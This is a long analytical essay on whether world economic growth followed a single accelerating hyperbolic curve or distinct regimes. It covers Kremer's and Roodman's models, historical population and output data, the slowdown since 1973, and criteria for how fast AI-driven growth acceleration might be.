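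This helps reconcile the surges with Zahid and colleagues' steady average. If a region's population grew tenfold in 720 years and then did not grow for 5,000 years, its growth over the whole period would average 0.04 percent a year. Farming would have raised population permanently but its growth rate only temporarily. That fits the S-curve version of the regime reading better than Hanson's version, in which farming permanently raises the growth rate.

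Christiano disputed that the surges were evidence for separate growth regimes. He had tried fitting curves to simulated economies with continuous but random growth, and individual runs looked much like Garfinkel's graphs. Two exponential curves could fit those runs well even though no break had occurred. He also objected that the supposed cause changed from region to region. In most regions people had already been farming, and "the beginning of intensive agriculture" seemed to mean the date when population started rising faster, in which case it can't explain the rise.

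Garfinkel was unsure whether researchers had defined intensive agriculture independently of the population curves. He gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data were almost useless for choosing between the readings. The results from Kyushu and the European cemeteries partly answer Christiano's objection, because they measure time from the first evidence of farming in each place. They show that farming could set off a surge, but not that growth stayed faster afterwards.

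The radiocarbon record is also weakest for the centuries most relevant to this question. Archaeologists use radiocarbon dating less systematically for periods after prehistory, when they can rely on other evidence, so the central Mediterranean curve is hard to interpret after about 700 BCE and can't show whether growth accelerated between 1 CE and 1700.

### The Chinese record

China has written population counts for much of that period. A Han dynasty census in 2 CE recorded nearly 60 million people, and a Ming count in 1393 recorded about the same number. Between those dates, the counts rose and fell sharply. They fell by more than half after the Han dynasty collapsed, partly because many people died and partly because officials lost track of the survivors. Changes in registered population can therefore reflect the strength of the state as well as the number of people alive.

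China was large enough for its crises to affect the world total. Kremer's table shows no growth in world population from 1200 to 1300, which he links to the Mongol invasions, and none from 1600 to 1650, when the Ming dynasty collapsed and the Thirty Years' War devastated Germany. Because of such crises, an estimated growth trend depends heavily on its start and end dates. China's two counts of 60 million, fourteen centuries apart, suggest no growth partly because the second, in 1393, came soon after decades of war and epidemics.

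In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel concluded that the best-grounded datasets were at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. Christiano thought the Chinese series was the only one in the document that could count as evidence on its own, but he thought continuous acceleration seemed to fit even that series after averaging over longer periods and allowing for a reasonable amount of noise. The record is consistent with continuous acceleration, but its swings are so large that it is also consistent with no acceleration before the final centuries.

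Income per person followed a different path from population. Reconstructions of Chinese output suggest that it was high under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) and fell during the Qing dynasty (1644–1912), when population grew quickly. Medieval Italy and the early modern Netherlands also had long periods of prosperity that did not turn into sustained growth. These episodes are evidence against complete stagnation, but they give little support to a smooth curve, because high income in one century did not lead to faster growth in the next.

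### Why flat incomes do not prove stagnant technology

Technology and total output can grow even while income per person is flat or falling, because in a Malthusian economy the extra output supports a larger population. Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested this by comparing countries between 1 and 1500 CE. Places with better technology or more productive land had denser populations, but the effects on income per person were not significantly different from zero.

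Kremer's model shows how large this effect could be. He gives one third as a generous estimate of land's share of output. With land fixed and that share, income per person is proportional to

technology / population^(1/3)

If technology doubles, population can grow eightfold before income returns to its old level. Population growth of 0.04 percent a year would then require technology to improve by only about 0.013 percent a year. At those rates, a country's population could grow by a fifth over 500 years while its tools hardly improved and its peasants became no richer.

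Ashraf and Galor's evidence has the same weakness as the world totals. Their population figures come from McEvedy and Jones, so some of the link between technology and density may result from how those figures were estimated. Their income figures come from Maddison, whose early estimates cover few countries and vary little. Finding no effect in such data is only weak evidence that none existed.

The comparison is between places, so it does not show whether technology improved faster as the world's population grew. But it does rule out one simple argument for the regime reading, because flat incomes before 1700 do not imply that growth was also flat.

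### Crops that crossed the Atlantic

World population more than doubled between 1500 and 1800, from 425 million to 900 million in Kremer's table. Growth averaged 0.25 percent a year, up from 0.094 percent over the previous five centuries. With a scale exponent of 0.55, the larger population would explain a rise to only about 0.13 percent.

Part of the difference may come from potatoes, maize and other American crops, which spread through Europe, Asia and Africa after 1492. Garfinkel called this a "flukey one-off event" that makes the underlying pattern of growth harder to see. New crops can raise the number of people the land supports, but the extra growth should fade once farmers have planted them wherever they grow well.

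The crops would have needed a very large effect to explain the whole surge. They would have had to raise world population in 1800 by about 60 percent to account for all growth above the medieval rate, or by about 40 percent to account for all growth above the hyperbolic curve's prediction. Even a smaller effect would make the surge a poor guide to what would have happened without the exchange.

The estimates for 1500 are also uncertain, because historians disagree widely about how many people lived in the Americas before European contact brought diseases that killed much of the population. Kremer's figures imply about 14 million. If the true number was 60 million, world population grew by about 0.15 percent a year in the sixteenth century instead of 0.25 percent, and the apparent jump in growth after 1500 is much smaller.

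Garfinkel noted that one could also treat the Columbian exchange as a product of technological progress. European ships could cross the Atlantic because of earlier improvements in navigation and shipbuilding, and a larger economy had more merchants and rulers who could pay for voyages. American farmers had spent thousands of years breeding maize and potatoes, which farmers elsewhere could then adopt. On this view, the exchange illustrates the ideas feedback loop, in which joining two populations makes the whole grow faster. But the size and timing of the gain depended on which plants grew on each side of the ocean, and a smooth curve could not have predicted either.

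## Economic theories that produce acceleration or a switch

Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use of an idea takes nothing away from anyone else. Mexican farmers still knew how to grow maize after farmers in Europe and China learned to. A field or a draft animal is different, because two families can't both have the full use of it. Roodman thinks the nonrivalry of ideas is probably central to the long-term speed-up in growth.

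The ideas feedback loop combines nonrivalry with the Malthusian economy:

1. Each person has some small chance of inventing something useful, so twice as many people produce about twice as many inventions.
2. Everyone can use each invention, so the same land and labour yield more output.
3. The extra output supports extra people, until income per person is back near subsistence.
4. The larger population invents faster than before, and the loop starts again.

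### From the loop to the hyperbolic equation

Kremer turned these steps into a few lines of algebra. Let P be population, A the level of technology and L land's share of output. With a fixed amount of land,

income per person = A / P^L

Since a Malthusian economy holds income per person constant, A and P^L must rise in proportion, which means that

growth rate of P = (growth rate of A) / L

If everyone is equally likely to invent something, and each invention improves technology by the same percentage, then

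growth rate of A = g × P

where g is the inventiveness of one person. Putting the last two lines together gives

growth rate of P = (g / L) × P

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. Output follows the same equation because it is proportional to population when income per person is constant.

In Kremer's regression, population growth rises by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people. If land's share is one third, this slope implies that a world of 100 million people would improve its technology by only 0.017 percent a year, enough for population growth of 0.05 percent. At 200 million people, both rates would be twice as high.

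The equation applies to everyone who shares ideas, not to each country separately. Kremer pointed out that Belgium was richer than the more populous Zaire because its skills and institutions let it use inventions from elsewhere. China and India were harder to explain because they had huge populations but produced little research, so he let each person's inventiveness rise with income. A sudden fall in population from war or plague then has two opposing effects on progress, because it leaves fewer people but makes them richer and so more inventive. With land's share at one third, more people would mean slower progress only if inventiveness rose faster than the cube of income. Over long periods this effect of income largely disappears, because population grows in response to better technology and income stays about the same.

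### How much one invention helps the next

The value B = 1 depends on the assumption that each invention improves technology by the same percentage, however advanced technology already is. The economist Charles Jones considered this arbitrary and proposed a more general rule:

yearly change in A = g × P × A^φ

The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects new discoveries. With φ = 1, the rule is the same as before. With φ = 0, each invention adds a constant amount to technology, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. With φ below 0, the amount itself also shrinks as technology advances.

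Kremer showed what this does to population growth. Dividing the rule by A gives a growth rate of g × P / A^(1−φ). Since A is proportional to P^L in a Malthusian economy, population growth is proportional to P raised to the power

B = 1 − L × (1 − φ)

| φ | B if land's share is 1/3 | B if land's share is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.70 |
| −3 | −0.33 | 0.60 |

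The smaller share comes from a version that includes capital, such as tools and buildings. People can accumulate capital as the economy grows, so land limits growth much less.

Hyperbolic growth therefore does not require φ to be exactly 1, so the loop is more robust than it first appears. But we can infer little from the historical value of B about how hard it was to find new ideas, because the implied φ depends heavily on land's share. If B is 0.55, φ is −0.35 when land's share is one third and −3.5 when it is 0.1.

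### Faster and faster growth without a singularity

Kremer adapted his theory from a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee. Lee's model also has fixed natural resources, a population that grows faster when people are better off, and technology that improves faster when there are more people. Lee and Kremer disagreed about why a larger population speeds up technology. Lee followed Ester Boserup, who argued that crowding forces people to adopt new methods. Kremer objected that rising incomes should then have reduced the effort to innovate, whereas for most of history income and the pace of innovation rose together.

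The mathematical difference between Lee's and Kremer's equations matters more for the singularity. Roodman explains that growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology in Lee's equations, but on population itself in Kremer's. Suppose output starts at 10 and its growth rate is proportional to its logarithm. The growth rate has doubled by the time output reaches 100, and it doubles again by 10,000 and again by 100 million. Each doubling takes the same number of years, so output becomes enormous but is finite on every date. On a hyperbolic curve with B = 1, the growth rate rises tenfold as output goes from 10 to 100, and output reaches infinity on a finite date.

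Very similar accounts of people and ideas can therefore lead to a singularity or to none, depending on the formula used to express them. If growth is 0.04 percent a year when world output is $1.6 billion and 4 percent when it is $73.6 trillion, then at $343 billion a logarithmic formula with one variable gives 2 percent growth and a power law gives 0.4 percent. World output passed $343 billion between 1500 and 1820, when growth averaged about 0.3 percent a year. This counts against the simplest logarithmic version, but Lee's model has two variables and can follow a wider range of paths.

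### Theories with a switch

Other economists built models in which the economy moves from one way of producing to another. Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's 2002 theory has a traditional technology that needs land and a modern one that needs only labour and capital. Both improve steadily from the start, but at first the modern technology is too unproductive for any firm using it to cover the cost of wages and capital. Once it becomes profitable, workers and capital move into it. Production then depends less on land, so income per person can keep rising even as the population grows.

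Output figures may show no sign of a coming switch. If the modern method starts out twice as expensive as the traditional one and its relative cost falls by 0.5 percent a year, nobody will use it for about 139 years, so its falling cost will not affect output during that time.

In Hansen and Prescott's theory, the modern technology can produce nothing until firms adopt it, unlike the industrial mode in Hanson's sum of exponentials. Growth is steady after the switch, which fits the regime-shift reading. The theory's weakness is that the modern technology improves at an assumed rate for generations while nobody uses it, whereas much real improvement comes from practice.

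In some related models, the modern sector opens only when population is large enough to support specialised work. Hanson suggested a similar minimum size for a new mode. Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura's model has a low-income and a high-income equilibrium, which Roodman interprets as giving luck a role in history.

In Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model, the feedback between population and technology itself causes the switch. Early on, technology changes so slowly that schooling brings little benefit, and parents use any extra income to raise more children. The growing population gradually speeds up innovation. Eventually, technology changes fast enough that educated workers have a clear advantage in keeping up with it, so parents start investing in schooling. Educated people innovate faster, which raises the return to education again. This second feedback loop can produce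 a fairly quick change even though the population growth that set it off was slow.

Roodman considers this perhaps the most comprehensive theory of the industrial transition. It accounts for the long Malthusian period, the takeoff and the later fall in birth rates. But a theory with this many interacting parts could also match rather different histories, so the fact that it reproduces the broad sequence is limited evidence that the parts are right.

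According to Roodman, the work that went furthest in fitting such a model to historical data was Charles Jones's in 2001. Jones simulated population and income from 25,000 BCE, with φ set at 0.5. By the twentieth century, his simulated economy produces about 110,000 times as many new ideas a year as at the start. He divided the increase into three factors, which multiply together:

| Cause | Factor |
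|---|---|
| More people to have ideas | 108 |
| Help from earlier discoveries | 4 |
| A larger share of resources rewarding inventors | 245 |

On a logarithmic scale, the rewards account for nearly half of the increase. Jones treated them as a measure of property rights, which the loop between people and ideas did not determine. His results therefore support the loop but suggest that the increase also depended heavily on changing institutions. They also depend on the model, since nobody can count the ideas people had in 25,000 BCE or measure how well they were rewarded.

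### When output stops producing people

The third step of the loop fails once people respond to higher incomes by having fewer children, as they do in the demographic transition. The loop can cause this by itself, because technology eventually improves too fast for population growth to hold incomes down. With land's share at one third, population must grow by 0.3 percent a year to keep income per person constant when technology improves by 0.1 percent a year. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, population must grow by 3 percent. World population growth never exceeded about 2.1 percent a year, so incomes had to rise.

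In a fuller version of his model, Kremer assumed that population takes time to catch up with technology, so income rises gradually. He also assumed, in line with the evidence, that population growth falls as income rises once people are rich enough. Population growth in the model therefore first accelerates and then declines, without any outside event causing the change.

Galor attributes the fall in births to advancing technology, which raises the demand for skills. Parents have limited time and money, so giving each child a longer education means having fewer children. In Galor and Weil's model, the demand for education depends more on how fast technology is changing than on how advanced it is, because education is most useful when methods keep changing. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20.

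After the transition, extra output makes people richer but no longer adds many people. What happens next depends on φ. Kremer showed that if φ is 1, a constant population keeps improving technology at a constant rate. If φ is below 1, progress slows unless the number of people keeps rising, and its long-run rate is

growth rate of A = (growth rate of P) / (1 − φ)

With φ = 0.5, population growth of 1 percent a year supports technical progress of 2 percent a year. With φ = −3, it supports only 0.25 percent. In both cases, progress tends towards zero if population stops growing, unless something else, such as AI, increases the amount of research.

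This is a strong reason to doubt that a hyperbolic curve fitted to the past will continue. It doesn't fully explain recent history, though, because US output per person kept growing steadily while population growth fell. Roodman argues that acceleration is easier for economic theory to explain than two centuries of steady growth.

### Why steady growth needs an assumption

Most economists are more familiar with models of steady growth, which descend from Robert Solow's work in the 1950s. In these models, people reinvest part of their output in capital, but technology and the number of workers grow at fixed rates set from outside. Roodman uses a simple example to show how much depends on this assumption. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output in the first generation. In each later generation, all four inputs increase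 by the previous generation's output, so in the second generation they double to two units each. Doubling labour, capital and education doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, to four units.

The table extends his example by one generation and adds a version in which technology never changes.

| Generation | Each input, including technology | Output | Each input, with technology fixed at 1 | Output |
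|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 | 8 |

With fixed technology, output doubles every generation, which is ordinary exponential growth. When people can also invest in technology, output grows fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold. The result is much too extreme to be a forecast, but the reason for the acceleration is realistic, because societies do spend some of their wealth on finding better methods.

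### One set of equations with two outcomes

The basic version of Roodman's resource simulation is a less extreme economy with the same four inputs. Its output is

technology × capital^0.3 × population^0.3 × education^0.3

with natural resources held constant. People reinvest fixed shares of output in all four inputs. Each year, 0.1 percent of technology disappears, as do 3 percent of capital and 2 percent of both population and education. As technology advances, somewhat less of the reinvestment adds people and somewhat more adds education.

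Population starts at 1 and the other three inputs at 0.03117, to represent a Stone Age economy with plenty of people and few tools. The economy can't support so many people, so population falls for about 500 years. The economy then stands still for a long time before growth explodes around 1800. If the three inputs start at 0.03107, a third of one percent lower, the economy never takes off and instead declines, because losses exceed reinvestment.

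Both histories pass close to a threshold like the one in Roodman's stochastic model, where reinvestment almost exactly replaces what the economy loses. Output changes so slowly there that it looks stagnant, until growth or decline takes over. The simulation shows that such histories are possible, but the date of the explosion is not evidence for the model, because Roodman chose the higher starting value to put it near 1800.

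The equations and their constants stayed the same throughout the first history, although someone with only its output figures would naturally look for an event that changed how the economy worked. A sharp turn in the data is therefore not enough to show that the underlying laws changed.

Growth can follow a smooth curve even if it has several causes. In Jones's model, three causes multiply to produce one total, which would look smooth if one sped up while another slowed down. We can therefore use evidence about what changed, such as Britain's move from crops and wood to coal, to distinguish between explanations that fit the output curve equally well.

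Roodman shows that when one input in such a system approaches infinity, the others either do so at the same moment or collapse. Near that date, each input that is growing toward infinity closely follows the simple hyperbolic equation, so a single equation is a reasonable summary. Long before that date, the inputs can move in different directions, as population and technology do in the first centuries of his simulation. The theoretical case for using one curve is therefore weakest for the early farming era.

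### Whether ideas drove farming-era growth

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel argues that Kremer's model probably overstates the role of innovation before modern times. He bases this on what he describes as fairly shallow reading on the history of agriculture. The sources of growth he lists for the farming era include cleared land and extra animals. These don't spread freely as ideas do, and clearing becomes harder as the good land runs out. If these were the main sources of growth, a larger population would not have made growth faster.

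But the line between innovation and other growth is hard to draw. Garfinkel's other examples, better crops and improvement through practice, fit the ideas feedback loop quite well. A new variety of wheat may have taken centuries to reach another region, but Kremer's argument allows for long delays if useful knowledge eventually spreads.

One commenter on Garfinkel's post asked for a concrete account, without abstractions such as "knowledge", of how people who talk and work together for a few generations produce continuous growth. Christiano answered that in nearly all industries, people inherit methods, use them, and make them a little better. This is plausible and explains why technology improves, but it doesn't explain why technology should improve twice as fast when there are twice as many people. Garfinkel found higher population "a fairly unsatisfying underlying cause" of the changes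 around the industrial revolution.

### Acceleration when ideas get harder to find

Garfinkel also found that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data. The exponent φ could be such a parameter. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied American research and productivity between 1930 and 2015 and concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. Their figures imply a φ of about −2.1 if research effort means the number of researchers. Roodman recalculated it as about −3 for a model in which effort means spending. With land's share at one third, either value would make B negative, so growth would slow as the economy got larger.

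Roodman replies that falling returns to research can coexist with accelerating growth, because a larger economy can afford more research. If a given amount of spending produces half as much progress as before but total spending quadruples, technology still improves twice as fast. With computer chips, for example, each gain in speed costs more than the last, but the world also has far more money to spend on it. In his four-input model, a constant level of output is unstable as long as φ is above −9, so even −3 is well within the range that allows an explosion.

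That large margin comes from his assumption that natural resources have a share of 0.1. If the share were one third, the limit would be −2, and an estimate of −3 would not meet the condition. Combining Kremer's larger share with the estimates of φ is questionable too, because his share describes poor farming economies and the estimates come from the modern United States. The objection therefore weakens a forecast of renewed acceleration more than it weakens the claim that growth accelerated in the distant past.

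Roodman calculates a φ of about 0.2 (standard error 0.18) from his long-run estimate of B, and concludes that ideas show no clear tendency to get harder to find over the whole period. This is weak evidence, because the value of φ depends on the model used to derive it from B. Kremer's formula gives −0.35 or −3.5 for the same B.

The reply also holds only if research effort grows with output. That is reasonable if money can buy more laboratories, instruments and computing power. But if research is limited mainly by the number of capable people, part of any extra spending will just raise their wages. Once higher output no longer leads to more people, the number of researchers can still grow for a while as a larger share of the population is trained, but the share of people who do research cannot rise forever.

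## Growth since 1950 as a test of the single-curve forecast

The best-known single-curve forecast is von Foerster and colleagues' 1960 prediction that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population figures for years after 1960 are a fair test of it because nobody could have used them to fit the curve.

The forecast failed long before that date. According to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, the United Nations announced that world population had reached 8 billion on 15 November 2022. The formula gives 45 billion for that day. For 1 July 2026 it gives about 480 billion, while the United Nations projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) is 8.30 billion.

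Population growth peaked at about 2.1 percent a year around 1970 and has slowed since. The rough averages below are based on the years in which population passed each billion, as listed by the website FindEasy. The 2022 date for the eighth billion and the projected growth rate for 2026 come from the United Nations.

| World population | Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 billion | 1960–1974 | 2.1% |
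| 4 to 5 billion | 1974–1987 | 1.7% |
| 5 to 6 billion | 1987–1999 | 1.5% |
| 6 to 7 billion | 1999–2011 | 1.3% |
| 7 to 8 billion | 2011–2022 | 1.2% |
| 8.3 billion | 2026 | 0.8% |

World population took 123 years to grow from one billion to two, another 47 to reach four billion and another 48 to reach eight. Under von Foerster's formula, which has a scale exponent near 1, the last doubling should have taken about half as long as the one before and ended in the late 1990s. *Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz, 2026) reports United Nations projections in which population peaks at about 10.3 billion in 2084, so it may never double again.

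### World output since 1950

The result is less one-sided for world output, the measure in dispute. In Maddison's figures, output grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, at 4.9 percent a year. The table compares actual growth with the rate that Roodman's preferred curve implies at the midpoint of each period, ignoring shocks. This comparison is biased in the curve's favor because Roodman used these same years to estimate it.

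| Period | Output at end (trillions of 1990 dollars) | Actual growth per year | Growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | 16.0 | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| 1973–2000 | 36.8 | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| 2000–2019 | 73.6 | 3.7% | 5.8% |

World output grew at more than twice the curve's rate until 1973 and has grown more slowly than the curve since. The International Monetary Fund puts world growth at 3.5 percent in 2025, 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The curve implies growth of well over 7 percent in 2026.

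The World Bank's numbers are lower because it values each country's output at market exchange rates, which gives less weight to fast-growing poorer countries. The World Bank (2026) forecast growth of 2.6 percent for 2026. In its *GEP June 2025 Foreword* (2025), the bank expected growth to average 2.5 percent in the 2020s, the slowest of any decade since the 1960s. In June 2026 it still expected the 2020s to be the weakest decade since the 1960s (Fortune, 2026).

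Growth before 1973 was so rapid that, despite the later slowdown, world output in 2019 was ahead of a curve with Roodman's constants that started from actual output in 1950. That curve would not have reached the 2019 level until well after 2030. But this lead doesn't support the single-curve reading, because if a larger economy grows faster, the early lead should have brought further acceleration, and growth slowed instead.

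### How many doublings the slowdown covers

The slowdown since 1973 covers only 53 of the twelve thousand years in Roodman's series, but it is much more significant if accelerations depend on doublings of output rather than years, as Christiano expects. Output grew 4.6-fold between 1973 and 2019, and growth at the World Bank's average of 2.5 percent a year adds almost another fifth by 2026. That makes about 2.4 of the nearly 16 doublings since 10,000 BCE. With a scale exponent of 0.55, the growth rate should have risen 2.5-fold over those 2.4 doublings, but it fell by more than a third.

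The two thousand years after 1000 BCE may be a precedent, because population growth in Kremer's figures never exceeded its early peak in that period. Population rose from 50 million to 265 million, which is also about 2.4 doublings. Measured in doublings, the present slowdown has therefore lasted about as long as the longest earlier one. The ancient figures are shaky, but they suggest that a slowdown of this length doesn't rule out later acceleration.

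One interpretation is that the hyperbolic process ended when fertility fell. Births per woman have fallen from about four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), so higher output no longer brings many more people. Slower population growth directly accounts for about two thirds of the fall in output growth, from 4.9 percent a year in 1950–1973 to 3.1 percent in 2026. The rest comes from slower growth in output per person, now about 2.3 percent a year, down from nearly 3 percent.

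Lower fertility is not a complete explanation, however. In the version of Kremer's model with B = 1, technology improves in proportion to the number of people, even if they stop having large families. The world had twice as many people in 2022 as in 1974, so technology should have been improving twice as fast, but growth in output per person shows no sign of this. A complete explanation also requires that inventions become harder to make as technology advances, or that the extra people contribute less to research than the model assumes.

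The acceleration may also be only interrupted, as it may have been in antiquity. Roodman allows for both this and a lasting slowdown. The ancient precedent gives limited support for expecting a recovery, because survivors of a plague or an empire's collapse could still turn extra food into extra people. That link is much weaker today, so acceleration would need some other way to turn output into more research.

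The slowdown also fits the view that industry is a single regime with its own steady growth rate. Growth averaged 3.1 percent before 2000 and 3.7 percent in the next two decades, even though output more than quadrupled. But 2.4 doublings are few compared with the roughly eight Hanson found in each of his earlier modes. The steady rate also may not last. If output per person kept growing at 2.3 percent while population stopped growing, total output growth would slow to 2.3 percent. Supporters of this view would then have to define the regime by output per person, which grew very little during the farming era.

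All three interpretations fit the record since 1973, but the fertility explanation seems the strongest because it identifies a change in the process that is supposed to produce acceleration. It is compatible with a single curve before 1950 and gives no reason to extend that curve now. More data would help decide between the interpretations only slowly, because output growing at 3.1 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. Two more doublings without acceleration would last until the early 2070s, and the slowdown would then be almost twice as long, measured in doublings, as the one in antiquity.

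### Productivity growth in constant amounts

Steady percentage growth may itself be the wrong description of the industrial era. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones and colleagues, February 2026) tests this by comparing an additive model, in which productivity grows by a similar amount each year, with an exponential model, in which it grows by a similar percentage.

Over short periods, it is hard to distinguish a model in which productivity grows by a constant amount each year from one in which it grows by a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 1 and grows by 2 percent in the first year, after ten years it reaches 1.20 in the first model and 1.22 in the second. After 40 years, it reaches 1.80 and 2.21.

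The main data cover the United States from 1890 to 2022, excluding 1942 to 1946. Both models let the trend drift. For each year, Jones and colleagues estimated the trend from data up to then, forecast productivity ten years ahead, and scored each model by the probability it had given to the actual result. They initially put 90 percent of the weight on the exponential model, then adjusted the weights gradually based on the scores.

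The weights barely moved until about the 1970s. By the end of the sample, almost all the weight was on the additive model, whose typical ten-year forecast error was about a third smaller. The sizes of the random shocks came from the full sample, which could have let later data influence the forecasts, but re-estimating the sizes with only earlier data led to the same conclusion.

After 1947, US productivity rose each year by about 2.5 percent of its 1947 level. That was 2.5 percent growth at first, but only 1.25 percent 40 years later, once productivity had doubled. The additive model predicts the productivity slowdown that economists have tried to explain.

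Jones and colleagues also compared the models in 23 countries from 1950 to 2022. The additive model had smaller ten-year errors in 22 of them, typically by about 44 percent. They name Ireland as the exception in the text, but in their country results it is Greece. Productivity rose in nearly straight lines in South Korea and Taiwan, even during their "miracle growth". The result for China was ambiguous because growth there changed sharply around 1980.

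Professional forecasts of US productivity were also closer to the additive model, and between 2010 and 2020 that model predicted better than the professionals did. The comparison with professionals is useful because a new statistical model can easily beat a weak alternative that nobody uses.

The additive result counts against a single hyperbolic curve that continues through the present. Hyperbolic growth accelerates more than exponential growth, so if productivity since the Second World War has curved upward less than an exponential, it is further still from a hyperbola. But total output also depends on population and capital, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject models that curve upward less than an exponential.

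This result is compatible with hyperbolic growth in the distant past. If each person adds a constant amount to technology (φ = 0) and land's share is one third, B is 0.67 as long as higher output supports more people. Such progress could therefore have produced hyperbolic growth in a Malthusian economy and stopped producing it after fertility fell.

Regimes with constant percentage growth also fit this evidence poorly. The regime reading fits better if regimes differ in the size of their yearly increments. In the US data, the yearly increment in productivity rose from about 2 percent of the 1890 level before the 1930s to about 7 percent of that level by 1950. The shift was large and fairly sudden, but it came well after the industrial revolution.

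### Nordhaus's tests of information technology

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether information technology was already causing a new acceleration in growth. The cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, but cheap computing alone cannot speed up the whole economy, because people still need food, energy and materials. The effect depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, especially labour.

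The elasticity of substitution measures how easily businesses can replace one input with another. If it is below 1, the scarce input holds growth back however cheap computing becomes. If it stays above 1, businesses rely more and more on information capital, which the economy can produce in growing quantities. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improved by 10 percent a year, growth exploded after about 70 years. Wages rose extremely fast, but labour's share of income became tiny.

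Nordhaus looked for six signs of such a process in US data:

| Expected sign | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | Peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Slow decline since 1960 | Negative |
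| Rising share of information capital | Rising overall, though not recently for computers | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains that appear in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

He also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were quickly getting cheaper. Across 89 categories since 1929, spending shifted slightly away from these goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

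Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year, which his simulation reached when capital received about 80 percent of income. He extended the trend in capital's share since 2000 and estimated that it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. This date is weak evidence because he assumed a straight line for a process that would speed up in his own theory. The absence of acceleration in his data is also limited evidence against a future singularity, since growth in the simulation took decades to rise sharply.

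These tests predate the recent surge in AI investment. Their data end in 2014 or 2015, and a journal version followed in 2021. World growth figures provide a partial update. According to Khaleej Times, the International Monetary Fund credits AI investment with helping to offset an energy shock in 2026. But the Fund's 3.1 percent growth forecast already includes that help, and building data centres raises output before anyone knows how much they will improve productivity.

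### The puzzle of steady growth

Growth theory has no simple explanation for two centuries of steady growth in US output per person, because standard models just assume that technology grows at a fixed rate. As Roodman notes, Charles Jones proposed population growth as the most plausible source of steady growth, but US population growth fell fourfold without a matching fall in the growth of output per person.

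Even if steady growth is an anomaly, acceleration need not return. The lack of a good explanation for steady growth is not evidence of how it will end. The theories that make it look unlikely also allow growth to decline, for example when ideas become harder to find and the number of researchers stops rising.

Growth may also have been less steady than the long-run average suggests. If Jones and colleagues are right, US productivity growth rose after about 1930 and then fell for decades, which would leave less of the puzzle to explain.

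Growth can also stay steady for a long time because rising research effort offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If φ is −3, productivity growth of 1 percent a year requires research effort to grow by 4 percent a year, or about sevenfold in 50 years. A country can achieve this by moving a larger share of its people into research, but not indefinitely.

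## Whether AI-driven acceleration would be smooth or sudden under each reading

If AI did speed up growth, it would not be safe to infer a gradual climb from the single curve or a jump from the regime reading, though each seems to imply as much. This is partly because people use "sudden" to mean three different things: that the growth rate jumps without passing through the values in between, that the whole change takes only a few years, or that nobody sees it coming.

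A change can be sudden in one of these senses and not in the others. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares AI progress to Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than its neighbours but nobody would want to ski down. He was discussing the researcher Tom Davidson's model, in which progress is continuous but AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

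### The four-year doubling criterion on a smooth curve

In 2018, Christiano proposed that a takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. By the same test, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on. This is usually interpreted to mean that the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling begins.

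A hyperbolic curve without shocks easily passes this test. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, so the doubling that follows a four-year doubling takes

4 × 2^(−B) years

If the doubling after a four-year doubling takes at least one year, output cannot have doubled in any earlier year, because growth was slower then. The curve therefore meets the criterion of a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling whenever B is at most 2. Roodman's and Kremer's estimates for world output and population are all well below 2. The limit on B is the same for doublings of eight and two years, or any other pair with a four-to-one ratio.

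The doubling-time rule also gives the time from the start of the four-year doubling to the start of the one-year doubling. It is the difference between the times left before the singularity at those two points:

(4 − 1) / (1 − 2^(−B)) years

| B | Length of the doubling after the four-year one | Start of four-year doubling to start of one-year doubling | Start of one-year doubling to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
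| 0.55 | 2.7 years | 9.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 4 years | 1.3 years |
| 3 | 0.5 years | 3.4 years | 1.1 years |

In the last row, the one-year doubling begins before the four-year doubling has finished, so the criterion fails.

A "slow" takeoff by this definition is still very fast. With B = 0.55, yearly growth rises from 16 to 100 percent in nine and a half years, while output grows about twelvefold. Christiano's example in *Hyperbolic growth*, which meets his criterion, has a five-year doubling that ends in 2040, a two-year doubling that ends in 2042, a one-year doubling that ends in 2043 and a half-year doubling soon after. A reader objected that long-range projections by the accounting firm PwC and the OECD show growth declining up to 2050.

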